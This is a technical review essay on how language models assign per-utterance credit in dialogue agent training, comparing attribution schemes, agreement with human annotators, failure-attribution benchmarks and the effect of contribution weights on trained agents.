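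The final reward model takes only text as input, so it has to learn from the wording which questions tend to make people uncomfortable. It seems to have learned a little of this, since it gave slightly higher rewards to utterances that met with a happy face when it was trained on credit assigned with the descriptions. When it was trained on credit assigned from the text alone, its rewards were practically the same whether or not an utterance met with a happy face.

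### Where zero lies

In these surveys, more than three quarters of the participants answered 70 or higher on a scale that goes up to 100, and only about 2% answered below 50. The published distribution suggests an average of about 78. A listener who answered 60 therefore enjoyed the conversation less than most, but o3-mini has to give the utterances a positive total of 60 because the values must add up to the score.

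Subtracting the average first would have left −18 points to explain, which is closer to what one wants to know. On a survey scale from −50 to 50, the same answer would have been +10. The amount of praise or blame to divide thus depends on where the questionnaire's designers happened to put zero. The same is true of the dresser sale's score of 8, since such conversations score 4 on average.

Only the request in the prompt constrains the weights to add up to the conversation's score. Even so, the sum of the trained reward model's predictions for a conversation's utterances typically missed the survey answer by about 5 points, compared with about 16 for always guessing the average. This is surprisingly accurate for a model given only the text, not the answer. But it doesn't show that the right utterances got the credit, because dividing the score equally among all the utterances would match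 the total exactly.

### Shares of a fixed total

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of request as a baseline for its own method, ITPO. The agents tutor a student in mathematics, help write a document, or question a patient and recommend a treatment, always with a simulated user. The attributing model gives each of the agent's utterances a share between 0 and 1, and the shares must add up to 1. The program then multiplies each share by the outcome.

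This attributing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is fairly small because calling a large commercial model throughout training would have been too slow and expensive. It is given the correct answer, but not the outcome. The correct answer is the solution to the problem, the document the user had in mind, or the right diagnosis and recommendation. Having the diagnosis, for example, helps the model identify the question that revealed the telling symptom, even if the patient answered it grudgingly. Most SOTOPIA scenarios, such as asking a friend to share a blanket, have no correct answer to provide.

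Multiplying the shares by the outcome loses much of this advantage. A consultation that ends in the wrong diagnosis has an outcome of 0, so every utterance gets 0, including a question that pointed in the right direction. In the mathematics task, an answer is either right or wrong, and the agent got only about 26% right before training. In roughly three quarters of those conversations, the attributing model divides the credit and the program multiplies every share by zero, leaving only a small deduction for length. The prompt also requires the shares to add up to 1 even when the conversation failed.

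ITPO itself replaces the request with a calculation. A second model, which learns from the outcomes of whole conversations, supplies a number e for each utterance as evidence of its contribution. In the normalised version of the method, a formula known as softmax turns these numbers into shares:

share of an utterance = exp(e ÷ η) ÷ the sum of exp(e ÷ η) over all the agent's utterances

The constant η controls how evenly the credit spreads. If the evidence for the three utterances of the dresser sale is 1, 2 and 3, an η of 0.4 divides the 8 points into 0.05, 0.60 and 7.35, while an η of 10 gives 2.40, 2.66 and 2.94. The formula therefore approaches singular attribution as η shrinks toward zero and equal division as η grows. Wang and colleagues also show that an utterance's share can represent the probability that it alone decided the outcome. This interpretation suits a conversation with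 a single turning point better than one in which several utterances contributed to the outcome.

### What happens in long conversations

Any scheme with a fixed total works less well for longer conversations, because the average share shrinks. A SOTOPIA episode has at most twenty moves, about ten per character, so the average share of a score of 8 is at least 0.8. A CANDOR conversation averages 159 messages, or about 80 per speaker, so if a speaker's shares must add up to 1, the average share is 0.0125. If the model writes shares to two decimals, the smallest nonzero share is 0.01. Giving every utterance that minimum would use 0.8 of the total and leave only 0.2 as extra weight for the utterances that mattered.

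In practice, a sensible model will give most utterances a weight of zero. That is surely right for the many that are just "Mhm" or "Yeah", but less so for patient listening that may have put the other person at ease.

LLM-GELI has a larger total to distribute, but a survey answer of 78 is still only about one point per utterance. The average also depends more on the length of the conversation than on the listener's mood. A speaker who makes 40 utterances and leaves the listener at 70 averages 1.75 points per utterance, while one who makes 120 and leaves the listener happier, at 90, averages only 0.75. Concentrating the points on a few important utterances would weaken this effect, but the prompt gives no guidance on how many there should be.

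A fixed total also means that an error in one weight causes errors in others. If o3-mini gives a joke ten points too many, the other utterances get ten too few between them. Under direct attribution, a mistake about one utterance doesn't affect the rewards of the others, except through the rule that normally only one should get a 3.

Direct attribution has the opposite weakness, because its total grows with every utterance. With a score of 8, eighty utterances with an average rating of 1 would receive a total of 213 points. This does not harm the training used by Yu and colleagues, which compares candidate utterances at one point in the conversation and never adds up the rewards. But a method that maximises the sum over the whole conversation would encourage the model to prolong it. After the buyer has accepted the price of $180, three thank-yous rated 1 each would give the seller another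 8 points, as many as the seller's utterance about the price.

Fixed shares reward shorter conversations instead. Wang and colleagues compare utterances at the same position in eight conversations that start from the same request. A tutor who gets the student to the right answer in two utterances earns an average of 0.5 per utterance, and one who needs ten earns 0.1. This preference may be reasonable for a tutor, as long as the student has understood the answer, but it could teach an agent meant to comfort someone to end the conversation too soon.

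## How far the weights agree with people, with other models and with themselves

Nobody knows the true contribution of an utterance in a real conversation, so researchers have compared contribution weights with the judgments of human annotators, other language models, or the same model on a second run. These comparisons can show that a model's weights are unreliable, but they can't establish that a weight is right. Few such comparisons have been made for conversations, and those have been small.

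### Annotators and other models

Yu and colleagues had four people annotate every utterance in 20 SOTOPIA episodes, at most 400 utterances in all. They compared these annotations with GPT-4o's using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4o's correlations with the four annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, with an average of 0.71, while the annotators' correlations with one another ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, with an average of 0.82. A standard correction for the annotators' inconsistency, which assumes that their errors are independent, puts GPT-4o's correlation with their shared view at about 0.78 and a typical annotator's at about 0.90. GPT-4o is a usable substitute for another annotator, but clearly a weaker one.

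Two raters' weights can correlate highly even when the raters disagree about which utterances matter most. Suppose the dresser's seller also makes three remarks about the weather. One rater gives these remarks 0 each, the opening question 1, the offer of free delivery 2 and the price 3. Another rater swaps the ratings for delivery and price. They disagree about what won the sale, yet their correlation is 0.88, mostly because they agree about the weather remarks. Almost any reader can identify small talk, although doing so is still useful for training.

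Yu and colleagues also had other language models assign the weights. The weights from every pair of models had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than values, above 0.7. Yu and colleagues conclude from these correlations that their method does not depend on GPT-4o, but they don't support this with results from agents trained on the other models' weights.

The correlation may also be somewhat inflated. Yu and colleagues call the numbers they compared "reward labels". If these are the ratings multiplied by the episode score G, all the models' labels share a factor that none of the models had to estimate. Suppose half the conversations score 9 and half score 1, and two models choose their ratings at random from 0 to 3. Their rewards would still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.24. Real SOTOPIA scores are usually less spread out, so the effect is probably smaller.

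### Whether the weights need to match human judgment

Yu and colleagues say that direct agreement with people is "not strictly necessary" for these labels, because the labels are only an intermediate step. In their view, it is enough that both language models and people judge the agents trained on the labels to be better. This is reasonable for training, as long as the errors in individual labels cancel out.

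If training on the weights produces a better agent, that is weak evidence that the weights measure contribution. On the hard scenarios, an agent trained on the goal weights reached a goal score of 7.21, and one trained on the relationship weights alone reached 7.24. If the first score showed that the goal weights correctly measure contributions to the goal, the second would show the same of the relationship weights, which are supposed to measure something else. Both results are better explained by the weights changing the agent's policy in a useful way.

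No one seems to have published a test of whether closer agreement with people produces better agents. Such a test could measure how well several attributing models or prompts agree with annotators, then train an agent on each set of weights. The argument from training also doesn't apply to reviewing a single conversation, where nothing cancels out the errors.

### The best and worst utterance

To test ITPO, the method that learns its rewards from the outcomes of whole conversations, Wang and colleagues had three experts mark the agent's best and worst utterance in each of 32 conversations. The experts worked independently first and then reached a consensus, which produced 64 marks. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58 of them. The rewards learned by the two versions of ITPO matched 47 and 48, and random choice would match 16 on average.

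These are good results, but the task was fairly easy. A chance level of one in four implies that the agent made only about four utterances in a typical conversation. Some answers may also have been guessable from an utterance's position. In one tutoring example that Wang and colleagues discuss, the highest reward goes to the tutor's first reply, which clears up an ambiguity in the student's question. If this is common, a rule that always picks the first reply might do well while ignoring the content of the conversation. The only baseline in the test was random choice.

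The experts also judged the quality of each response rather than its contribution, and the seller's invented rival buyer shows how far the two can differ. An attributing model could match every expert mark and still be wrong about what moved the outcome. (In tutoring and medical advice the two probably lie closer together than in haggling, since a good question usually does help to find the right answer.)

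Nor did the test include the much smaller attributing model that supplied weights for training, and Gemini's 58 matches reveal little about it.

### A correct total and a wrong split

For each conversation, the predictions of the reward model trained on o3-mini's weights add up to a total close to the listener's survey answer. The mean squared error of this total was about 25, compared with 172 for the best older method, or a typical error of about 5 points instead of 13.

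But a correct total doesn't show that the split is correct. With 80 utterances, there are 79 independent ways to move credit among them without changing the total.

The comparison with listeners' faces in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* does concern how the score is split among utterances, but the differences are tiny. Utterances that met with a positive expression scored 0.012 higher than the rest when the labels used face and voice, and 0.001 lower when they came from the text alone. The reported difference for humans is 0.087. For IRCR, an older method that gives every utterance in a conversation the same credit, the difference was 0.008. Since each reward model was trained only once, the gap between 0.008 and 0.012 could easily be noise.

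Facial expressions are an imperfect standard, because listeners smile out of politeness and a serious remark may do more for a conversation than a joke. The figures also measure the final reward model, which reads only text, so o3-mini's own weights may have tracked the listeners' reactions better than the figures suggest.

### How raters can agree and be wrong

Agreement among raters is evidence of accuracy only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and these raters might do so for several reasons.

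Annotators share intuitions about how conversations work. Most readers will credit the last offer before a deal and overlook the passing remark about smoking that won over the buyer with asthma. If four annotators all overlook the remark, their weights will still correlate highly.

Language models also learn from much the same text, and many learn from one another's output, so agreement among five models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent raters. The correlations above 0.7 between models could arise because the models all recognised the important utterances or because they all learned the same conventions about which utterances sound important.

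Every rater who reads the whole transcript knows how it ended. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. They mention a catalogue of 14 failure types drawn from 150 runs, in which failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs. Two people who read only the failed runs will both blame a missing check, even if it didn't cause the failure.

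An easy way to measure the effect of the ending would be to take the dresser sale up to the mention of $180 and write two versions of the buyer's last message, one accepting and one refusing. If the opening question gets a 2 in the first version and a 0 in the second, the ending has changed its weight. That would be an error in prospective credit but may be legitimate in retrospective credit. No published study appears to have run this experiment on contribution weights for dialogue.

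### Failed runs with a labelled mistake

The closest thing to correct answers for these weights comes from failed runs of agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. Researchers label the step that caused each failure and test whether a language model can find that step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper calls an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step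 in only 14.2%. Showing a model the correct answer to the task did not reliably help. In *AgenTracer* (2025), seeing the answer raised GPT-4.1's step accuracy from 21.9% to 29.5% on the automatically built systems but made no difference on the hand-built one.

The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual, but the experts applied it by reading the logs and imagining the corrections, without rerunning anything. Experts doing this work disagree noticeably. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, the experts' first independent labels of the decisive step had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Runs also often contain more than one mistake to choose from. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a collection of 148 runs in which annotators found 841 errors.

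Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, doesn't need expert labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers insert one controlled error into a successful run and keep the case only if the run then fails. This has produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, although some have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves the single-agent runs out of its tests because models' attribution on them is already nearly saturated.

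A high score can come from recognising the planted text, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only that step's words. On 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, the classifier found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. The classifier can't detect that an agent has contradicted something it read earlier, so it must have relied on the style of the inserted steps.

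In the same runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without such training fell by at most 9. This is mildly reassuring about attributing models, which usually have no special training for the task, but reward models may have the same weakness as the fine-tuned models because they learn from labels in much the same way.

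Results on planted errors may not hold for errors that agents make themselves. On a second benchmark, a similar classifier that saw only the words of the current step scored 65.7% on planted errors, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On errors that agents had made themselves, it scored 20.0%, against 54.5% for GPT-4.1.

A step's position can also reveal the answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Their own data are closer to dialogue than most, because the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. By replaying the 596 failed runs, they found that only 66 contained an action after which the customer's goal could no longer be reached. In the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and by convention the label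 went to the point where it gave up. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

An attributing model that has to name the most critical utterance will name one in all 596 cases. The SOTOPIA prompt, under which most conversations should contain one utterance rated 3, has the same weakness. However, "the goal can no longer be reached" is a very strict standard for a conversation. A rude remark that cuts the chance of a sale from 60% to 30% matters a great deal but doesn't meet that standard, because the seller could still recover.

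Naagarajan and Streif also had a language model judge whether each customer had been served successfully. It labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and the probabilities it gave ranked the runs no better than chance, because success depended on the final state of a database and a conversation can end politely either way. If a model that assigns contribution weights also has to infer the outcome from the transcript, its weights may be based on an outcome that did not occur.

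All of these benchmarks cover only failures, and they mark one step as the cause, whereas a contribution weight is a matter of degree. No comparable benchmark seems to exist for persuasion, negotiation, tutoring or emotional support.

### Diagnoses checked by replay

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes the worth of a message as a counterfactual that one can either predict or execute. A model that assigns contribution weights predicts the counterfactual, while executing it means going back to the point before the message, changing the message and letting the run continue.

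In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested language models' proposed fixes for failed agent runs by carrying them out. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, by agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Thirteen language models each read every run and named one step to change and an action to replace it with. A program then restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement action and let the original agent continue. It did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

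In the placebo test, a program picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded. If this rate were not subtracted, a useless diagnosis would receive credit for the agent's second try. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, and no model repaired all the failures.

Canale and Soulis then graded the models by agreement instead of by repair. They labeled each failure with the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in agreement, choosing the consensus step 87% of the time, but eighth in actual repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43.

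That figure probably understates the connection, because a model can pick the right step and then propose a poor replacement, and because the ranking by repair is noisy, with no statistically significant difference between any pair of models. When a model chose the consensus step, the average gain was 48 points, compared with 31 for other steps, though some of this difference may be because models agree more on easy cases. Agreement therefore helps identify which steps matter, but it is a poor guide to which model assesses them best.

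The same experiment also compared results with and without hindsight. Four of the models watched the 62 runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action before an irreversible step such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45 points with hindsight and by 31 without it. The other three models showed no clear difference. Yu and colleagues found a large benefit from letting the attributing model see the ending. The shop runs suggest that this benefit may depend on the model, although a shop's records are much easier to interpret than a buyer's mood.

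Nobody appears to have graded contribution weights for dialogue in this way. Several groups already continue conversations many times from a chosen point to calculate credit, but they use the continuations for training or to replace the language model's estimated weights, not to measure how accurate those weights are.

### The same model asked twice

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* warns about prompt wording but does not measure its effect, and nobody else seems to have published such a measurement for dialogue weights. It is also unknown how much the weights change when the same model answers the same prompt again.

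Canale and Soulis again provide the best available figures. They had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the 62 failures a second time with the same prompt, and it chose the same step in 74% of them. When they reworded the prompt and presented the same information in a different order, it chose the same step in 71%. Rewording therefore added little to the variation already present between runs with the same prompt.

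The average score was fairly stable, at 37 points in the first round and 34 in the second, but the effects of individual diagnoses were not. Their correlation between the two rounds was 0.58, and they differed by 21 points on average. If contribution weights behave similarly, variation between repeated answers will matter little for training, where it averages out, but a lot for anyone who reads the weights of a single conversation. Averaging several answers would be an easy way to reduce random variation, but it would not remove a bias that every answer shares.

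Two likely biases of this kind are giving more weight to utterances near the end of a transcript and giving more weight to longer ones, regardless of their effect. These biases are hard to tell from good judgment in an ordinary transcript, because the last offer before a deal often does matter and a long utterance often contains more. No published work has measured either bias in dialogue weights, which would require conversations where the true effect is known.

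### A test with planted utterances

Researchers could create such conversations with a simulated buyer. A program sets the buyer's circumstances and the rule for its reactions, and a language model only puts those reactions into words. The seller follows a script with one planted utterance. In a comparison conversation, the seller follows the same script with a neutral remark in place of that utterance. Keeping the rest of the script the same defines the counterfactual being tested and prevents a later utterance from making up for the missing one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool that reruns an agent to find the step responsible for its failure, was similarly validated on artificial cases with known answers.

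For the dresser sale, the planted utterances might look like this:

| Planted utterance | What the buyer reveals | True effect on G | Why it is a good test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can deliver it for free." | has no car | +4 | sounds helpful and is |
| "I can deliver it for free." | came in a van | 0 | same words, no effect |
| "Nobody smokes in the house." | has asthma | +5 | sounds trivial |
| "You clearly have an eye for furniture." | cares only about the price | 0 | sounds persuasive |
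| "I need it gone by tonight." | haggles with anyone in a hurry | −2 | sounds harmless |

The first two rows guard against the problem that Xu and Gao found. A classifier that reads one utterance at a time can't tell the two rows apart, so a model can get both right only by connecting the offer with what the buyer said about transport. The buyer has to reveal the relevant fact at some point, or even a perfect reader would fail. The same language model should write the planted utterances and the rest of the script, so that the planted ones can't be identified by their style.

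The intended effects need checking before anyone uses the conversations, because the language model that plays the buyer may stray from the program. If G has a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 runs with the planted utterance and 50 without it estimate the effect to within about 0.8 points, with 95% confidence. Eight runs of each would leave a margin of about 2 points, which is too wide for most of the effects in the table but may be enough to show whether a large effect is positive or negative. On mathematics problems, *ForkGRPO* (2026) compared small numbers of continuations with a reference of 32. Two continuations gave the right sign for a step's effect 74% of the time, and eight did so 92% of the time.

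A restored conversation may also differ unintentionally from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools rarely failed and in 20 when tools failed more often. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator. A conversation with a language model can rarely be repeated exactly, so researchers can check for such differences by restarting some conversations without changes and confirming that their scores are distributed like those of the originals.

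The biases can then be measured one at a time:

- **Order:** the seller mentions the smoke-free house early in some conversations and late in others, and the program gives it the same effect in both.
- **Length:** the seller makes the offer of delivery in six words or in forty.
- **Outcome:** in some conversations the buyer's final decision is a coin flip, so that identical utterances precede both a sale and a refusal.
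- **Repetition and wording:** the attributing model rates each transcript several times, with the original prompt and with a reworded one.

We should expect some conversations in which no utterance made any difference, as in most of the failures that Naagarajan and Streif examined. The correct weights for such a conversation are all zero, so a model that assigns a 3 is attributing an effect to an utterance that had none.

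Ratings from 0 to 3 have no fixed value in points of G and can't represent harm, so the fairest measure for the SOTOPIA prompt is how well it ranks the utterances within each conversation by their true effects. The results should be compared with those of rules that require no understanding, such as picking the last or longest utterance. Human annotators should also rate the same transcripts. If their ratings correlated at 0.8 with one another but only 0.4 with the true effects, GPT-4o's average correlation of 0.71 with human annotators would be poor evidence that its weights are accurate.

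## Training on the weights: what improves and what goes wrong

Nobody yet has conversations in which each utterance's true contribution is known, so the main evidence for contribution weights comes from training agents on the weights. If the weights pick out the utterances that helped, agents trained on them should reach their goals more often than agents trained on cruder rewards. Several groups have made this comparison, with mixed results.

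### From ratings to a trained agent

Yu and colleagues train in three stages and start each model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. In the first stage, the policy learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, which takes about an hour on one GPU.

Next comes the reward model. Its training makes the following error as small as possible:

error = (predicted reward − reward derived from the weight)²

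Since the reward model is not given the partner's reply, it can at best predict the average reward of similar utterances in similar positions.

In the last stage, the imitating agent holds new conversations, which Yu and colleagues split into single moments. At each moment, GRPO compares sixteen candidate replies by their predicted rewards. This takes about 24 hours on eight processors. The conversation doesn't continue after the candidates, so each reply is judged only by its own predicted reward.

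Stopping there saves a lot of computing. A fair comparison at every later point would require a new group of candidates after each earlier candidate. With sixteen candidates for each of ten utterances, that would take 16¹⁰ conversations, or about a trillion. *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional support agents, avoids comparing replies turn by turn in matched conversations for this reason. But stopping there also means that whatever a reply leads to later in the conversation can influence training only through the reward model's prediction.

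### Comparing moments and comparing replies

The attributing model compares utterances from different moments of one conversation, while GRPO compares different replies at the same moment. In the dresser sale, the model rated the price (3) as mattering more than the opening question (1). GRPO requires information about whether another opening would have been better than that question, which the ratings for a single conversation don't contain.

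The reward model can fill the gap by learning from many conversations. Suppose that in forty of them the buyer has just explained what they need. In twenty, the seller then offers free delivery and gets an average reward of 5. In the other twenty, the seller chats about the weather and gets an average of 1. A reward model trained on all forty conversations will learn to score the delivery offer higher at this point, although the attributing model never compared the two replies.

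This works only if the ratings depend on what the seller said, not just on when the seller said it. An attributing model might give a 3 to almost any price, because naming a price is an important moment. The reward model would then predict nearly the same reward for $180 and $190, and the choice between them would depend on its small errors. GRPO magnifies these errors because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 5.02, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.98 produce the same advantages as 7, 5, 5 and 3.

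The reward model also needs training conversations that show alternative behaviours, such as insults. All of the conversations come from GPT-4o, which rarely produces insults, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn how much an insult harms a conversation. This problem may get worse as the policy trains and its replies become less like GPT-4o's. Yu and colleagues also train the reward model on the same data for sixty passes, which makes it easier for the model to memorise particular conversations.

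Wang and colleagues, who train tutoring, writing and medical agents, face a different version of the problem because they compare utterances from different conversations. The first utterances all answer the same request, so they are strictly comparable, but by the third, one student may have explained the whole problem and another hardly any of it. A later utterance can then look good because an earlier one was good. *MICA* also accepts inexact comparisons, and combines each utterance's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it.

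### Goal scores in SOTOPIA

The table shows the goal scores that Yu and colleagues report for different ways of turning ratings into rewards. The last column gives the score without reinforcement learning, where the imitating agent wrote several replies and the reward model picked one.

| Reward | Trained, hard scenarios | Trained, all scenarios | Picking the best reply, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
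| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 7.80 | – |
| Uniform | 5.61 | 6.76 | 6.79 |
| Singular | 6.64 | 7.72 | 7.07 |
| Scaled | 6.74 | 7.97 | 7.20 |
| Direct | 7.21 | 8.11 | 6.97 |
| Direct, three dimensions | 7.81 | 8.57 | 6.85 |
| Direct, without hindsight | 6.69 | – | – |

On the hard scenarios, only direct attribution with hindsight improved on imitation. Scaled attribution uses the same ratings but brought no improvement, so having a language model identify the important utterances was not enough by itself. On the full set, scaled attribution did slightly better than imitation.

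In the last column, scaled attribution comes first, and the combination of three dimensions, by far the best in training, is barely ahead of uniform rewards. If its reward model were simply the most accurate at rating replies, it should also have been the best at picking them, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain its lead in training.

One possible explanation is that picking a reply keeps the agent close to what it would have said anyway, while thousands of training steps can change how it talks. The combined reward may have led the policy to a style that the imitating agent hardly ever produces, in which case picking among that agent's replies could not have revealed the benefit.

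These differences may also be due to chance. Each figure for the hard scenarios comes from 140 conversations. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2.5, which seems plausible for a ten-point scale, the difference between two agents has a standard error of 0.3. The gap between 7.20 and 6.85 could then easily arise by chance, and the larger gap between scaled and direct attribution in training (6.74 and 7.21) is only about one and a half standard errors. Yu and colleagues report that their method's advantage is statistically significant, but such a test covers only the variation between conversations, and a second training run with the same rewards might produce a different agent.

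Some of their other results suggest that this variation is large. Training on believability alone (how natural the character seems) gave a goal score of 6.93, higher than training on scaled attribution of the goal itself. But adding believability to the other three dimensions lowered the score from 7.81 to 6.30. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with the goal and interferes with the reward model. That would explain the drop, but it makes the high score from believability alone hard to explain.

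The best agent's score also varies between evaluations. With GPT-4o as the partner, Yu and colleagues report 7.17 in their main comparison and 7.39 in a later one, while Feng and colleagues got 6.68 in their rerun. These differences are as large as most of the differences between the reward schemes.

### Are the weights better than random ones?

An agent might improve because its rewards vary from one utterance to the next, whether or not the right utterances get more. Random weights are a good test of this. Wang and colleagues drew random shares that add up to 1, with every possible division equally likely. They compared these with the shares their attributing model assigned and with giving every utterance the full outcome.

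The table shows the final scores for a small policy model with 3 billion parameters. Each score is the task result minus a length penalty, which comes to about 5 points per thousand tokens in the published figures. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it subtracts the average reward of the other conversations in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Task and algorithm | Undivided outcome | Random shares | Attributing model's shares |
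|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, RLOO | 21.82 | 24.01 | 22.59 |
| Writing, RLOO | 35.34 | 33.45 | 37.20 |
| Medicine, RLOO | 61.22 | 60.82 | 62.03 |
| Mathematics, GRPO | 21.41 | 20.71 | 22.57 |
| Writing, GRPO | 37.28 | 36.00 | 37.15 |
| Medicine, GRPO | 61.67 | 58.64 | 60.56 |

The attributing model's shares beat random shares in five of six cases, by 1.4 points on average, which is fairly good evidence that they contain useful information. Random shares can't contain any information about the conversation, so the one case where they did better shows how noisy these results are.

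The attributing model's shares are better than chance, but training on them was hardly better than training on the undivided outcome. It scored higher in four of six comparisons, and the average gain was only about half a point. A stronger attributing model might do better, since this one had only 14 billion parameters.

Output length partly explains the results. In the writing task, agents trained on the shares assigned by the attributing model matched the target document clearly better than agents trained on the undivided outcome (42.5 against 39.3 with GRPO). But they wrote almost three times as much, and the length penalty cancelled the gain.

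Results are less favourable for agents that use tools. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to serve simulated customers of an online shop. A program checks the shop's database at the end of each conversation, and the paper compares several ways of spreading the resulting credit across the agent's turns. Every version was trained on the same conversations for a single update, so the versions differed only in how the credit was spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained agent scored 0.522. Giving every turn equal credit raised this to 0.563. Concentrating the credit on the turns that changed the database in the right direction lowered it to 0.510, and moving the same concentrated credit to random turns gave 0.513.

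Their explanation is that exchanging a product takes five to eight calls to the shop's system. The agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it can change anything, and in 98% of conversations only the last call changed the database. Concentrated credit therefore left out most of the necessary steps, no matter which turns received it. When the researchers spread the same total over more turns, the disadvantage shrank, and it disappeared once every call got a share.

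The result doesn't carry over directly, because a reader can tell that the look-ups were necessary and an attributing model would probably give them some credit. But singular attribution, like any division that gives nearly all the credit to one utterance, has the same weakness. The comparison with randomly moved credit would also be valuable in SOTOPIA, where nobody seems to have tried it. It could be done by shuffling the ratings within each transcript and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Going by the hardware that Yu and colleagues list, each run would take about 210 processor-hours, so many laboratories could do five runs with real ratings and five with shuffled ones.

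### Why equal credit fails in SOTOPIA

Equal credit worked worst in SOTOPIA and best for the shop agents. In Wang and colleagues' work, it did nearly as well as the attributing model's shares. The results probably differ because the rewards reach the policy in different ways.

In the latter two studies, the algorithm compares whole conversations that start from the same task. If one tutor's conversation ends in a correct answer and another's does not, the algorithm makes all of the first tutor's utterances more likely. This is crude, but the task's difficulty cancels out because both tutors had the same task. Training with RLOO on the undivided outcome raised the medical agent's score from 24 to 61.

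Yu and colleagues instead pass the episode score through a reward model and then compare replies at the same point in a conversation. A reward model trained on uniform scores may learn mostly to recognise easy conversations, which doesn't help it choose between those replies. So the 5.61 is good evidence against uniform labels in this kind of training, but weak evidence against giving every utterance the same credit in general.

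### Noise and bias

Crediting every utterance with the full score is noisy, but under suitable conditions it is unbiased, so the errors average out. Contribution weights reduce the noise but introduce bias if they are wrong.

Suppose the dresser's seller chooses at random between two options for the second utterance. Asking whether the buyer has a car leads to an average final score of 6.5, and complimenting the buyer's taste leads to an average of 6.0. The scores for each option have a standard deviation of 3.

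With the full score as the reward, ten conversations of each kind are far too few to show reliably that the question is better. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.3, and the true difference is 0.5, so the question has the higher average only 65% of the time.

Suppose an attributing model always gives the question a weight of ⅓ and the compliment ⅔, because compliments sound persuasive. The average rewards are 2.2 for the question and 4.0 for the compliment. The standard error is only 0.7, so the compliment nearly always gets the higher average reward. If the model correctly gives the question ⅔ and the compliment ⅓, the question nearly always gets the higher average reward.

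| Conversations of each kind | Full score | Correct weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

*How often the better utterance gets the higher average reward*

Good weights can therefore greatly reduce the data needed for training, which is the best argument for using them. Yu and colleagues had conversations from just 100 scenarios, so training on the full score may have had too little data to work. If the weights are reversed, more data only makes training more certain to produce the wrong result. Nothing in the training would reveal the mistake, because the reward rises steadily as the agent learns to give compliments.

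The full score is unbiased only because the seller chose at random. If most of GPT-4o's compliments go to buyers who are already friendly, compliments will appear in better conversations without having improved them. A reward model can correct for this if the friendliness shows in the earlier messages.

Real weights are unlikely to be reversed so consistently. The attributing model will be right about some kinds of utterance, such as small talk, and wrong about others. Training then improves the agent in some respects and makes it worse in others, but the average goal score shows only the net effect.

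### Extra rewards that can't mislead

One kind of intermediate reward does not change which policy is best, even if the estimates behind it are wrong. In potential-based shaping, a function Φ, called the potential, estimates how promising each state of the conversation is. The extra reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits the 1999 result to Andrew Ng and colleagues and adds the condition that the potential must be zero at the end of the episode.

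The proof is easiest to follow with γ = 1. Suppose a language model puts the dresser sale's potential at 4 at the start, 5 after the first turn and 6 after the second, and the potential is 0 when the sale is over. The extra rewards are +1, +1 and −6, which add up to −4. Now suppose the seller gives a compliment in the second turn that leads the model to raise the potential to 9 instead of 6. The second reward rises by 3 to +4 and the third falls by 3 to −9, so the total is still −4. Every potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the starting value, which the seller can't influence.

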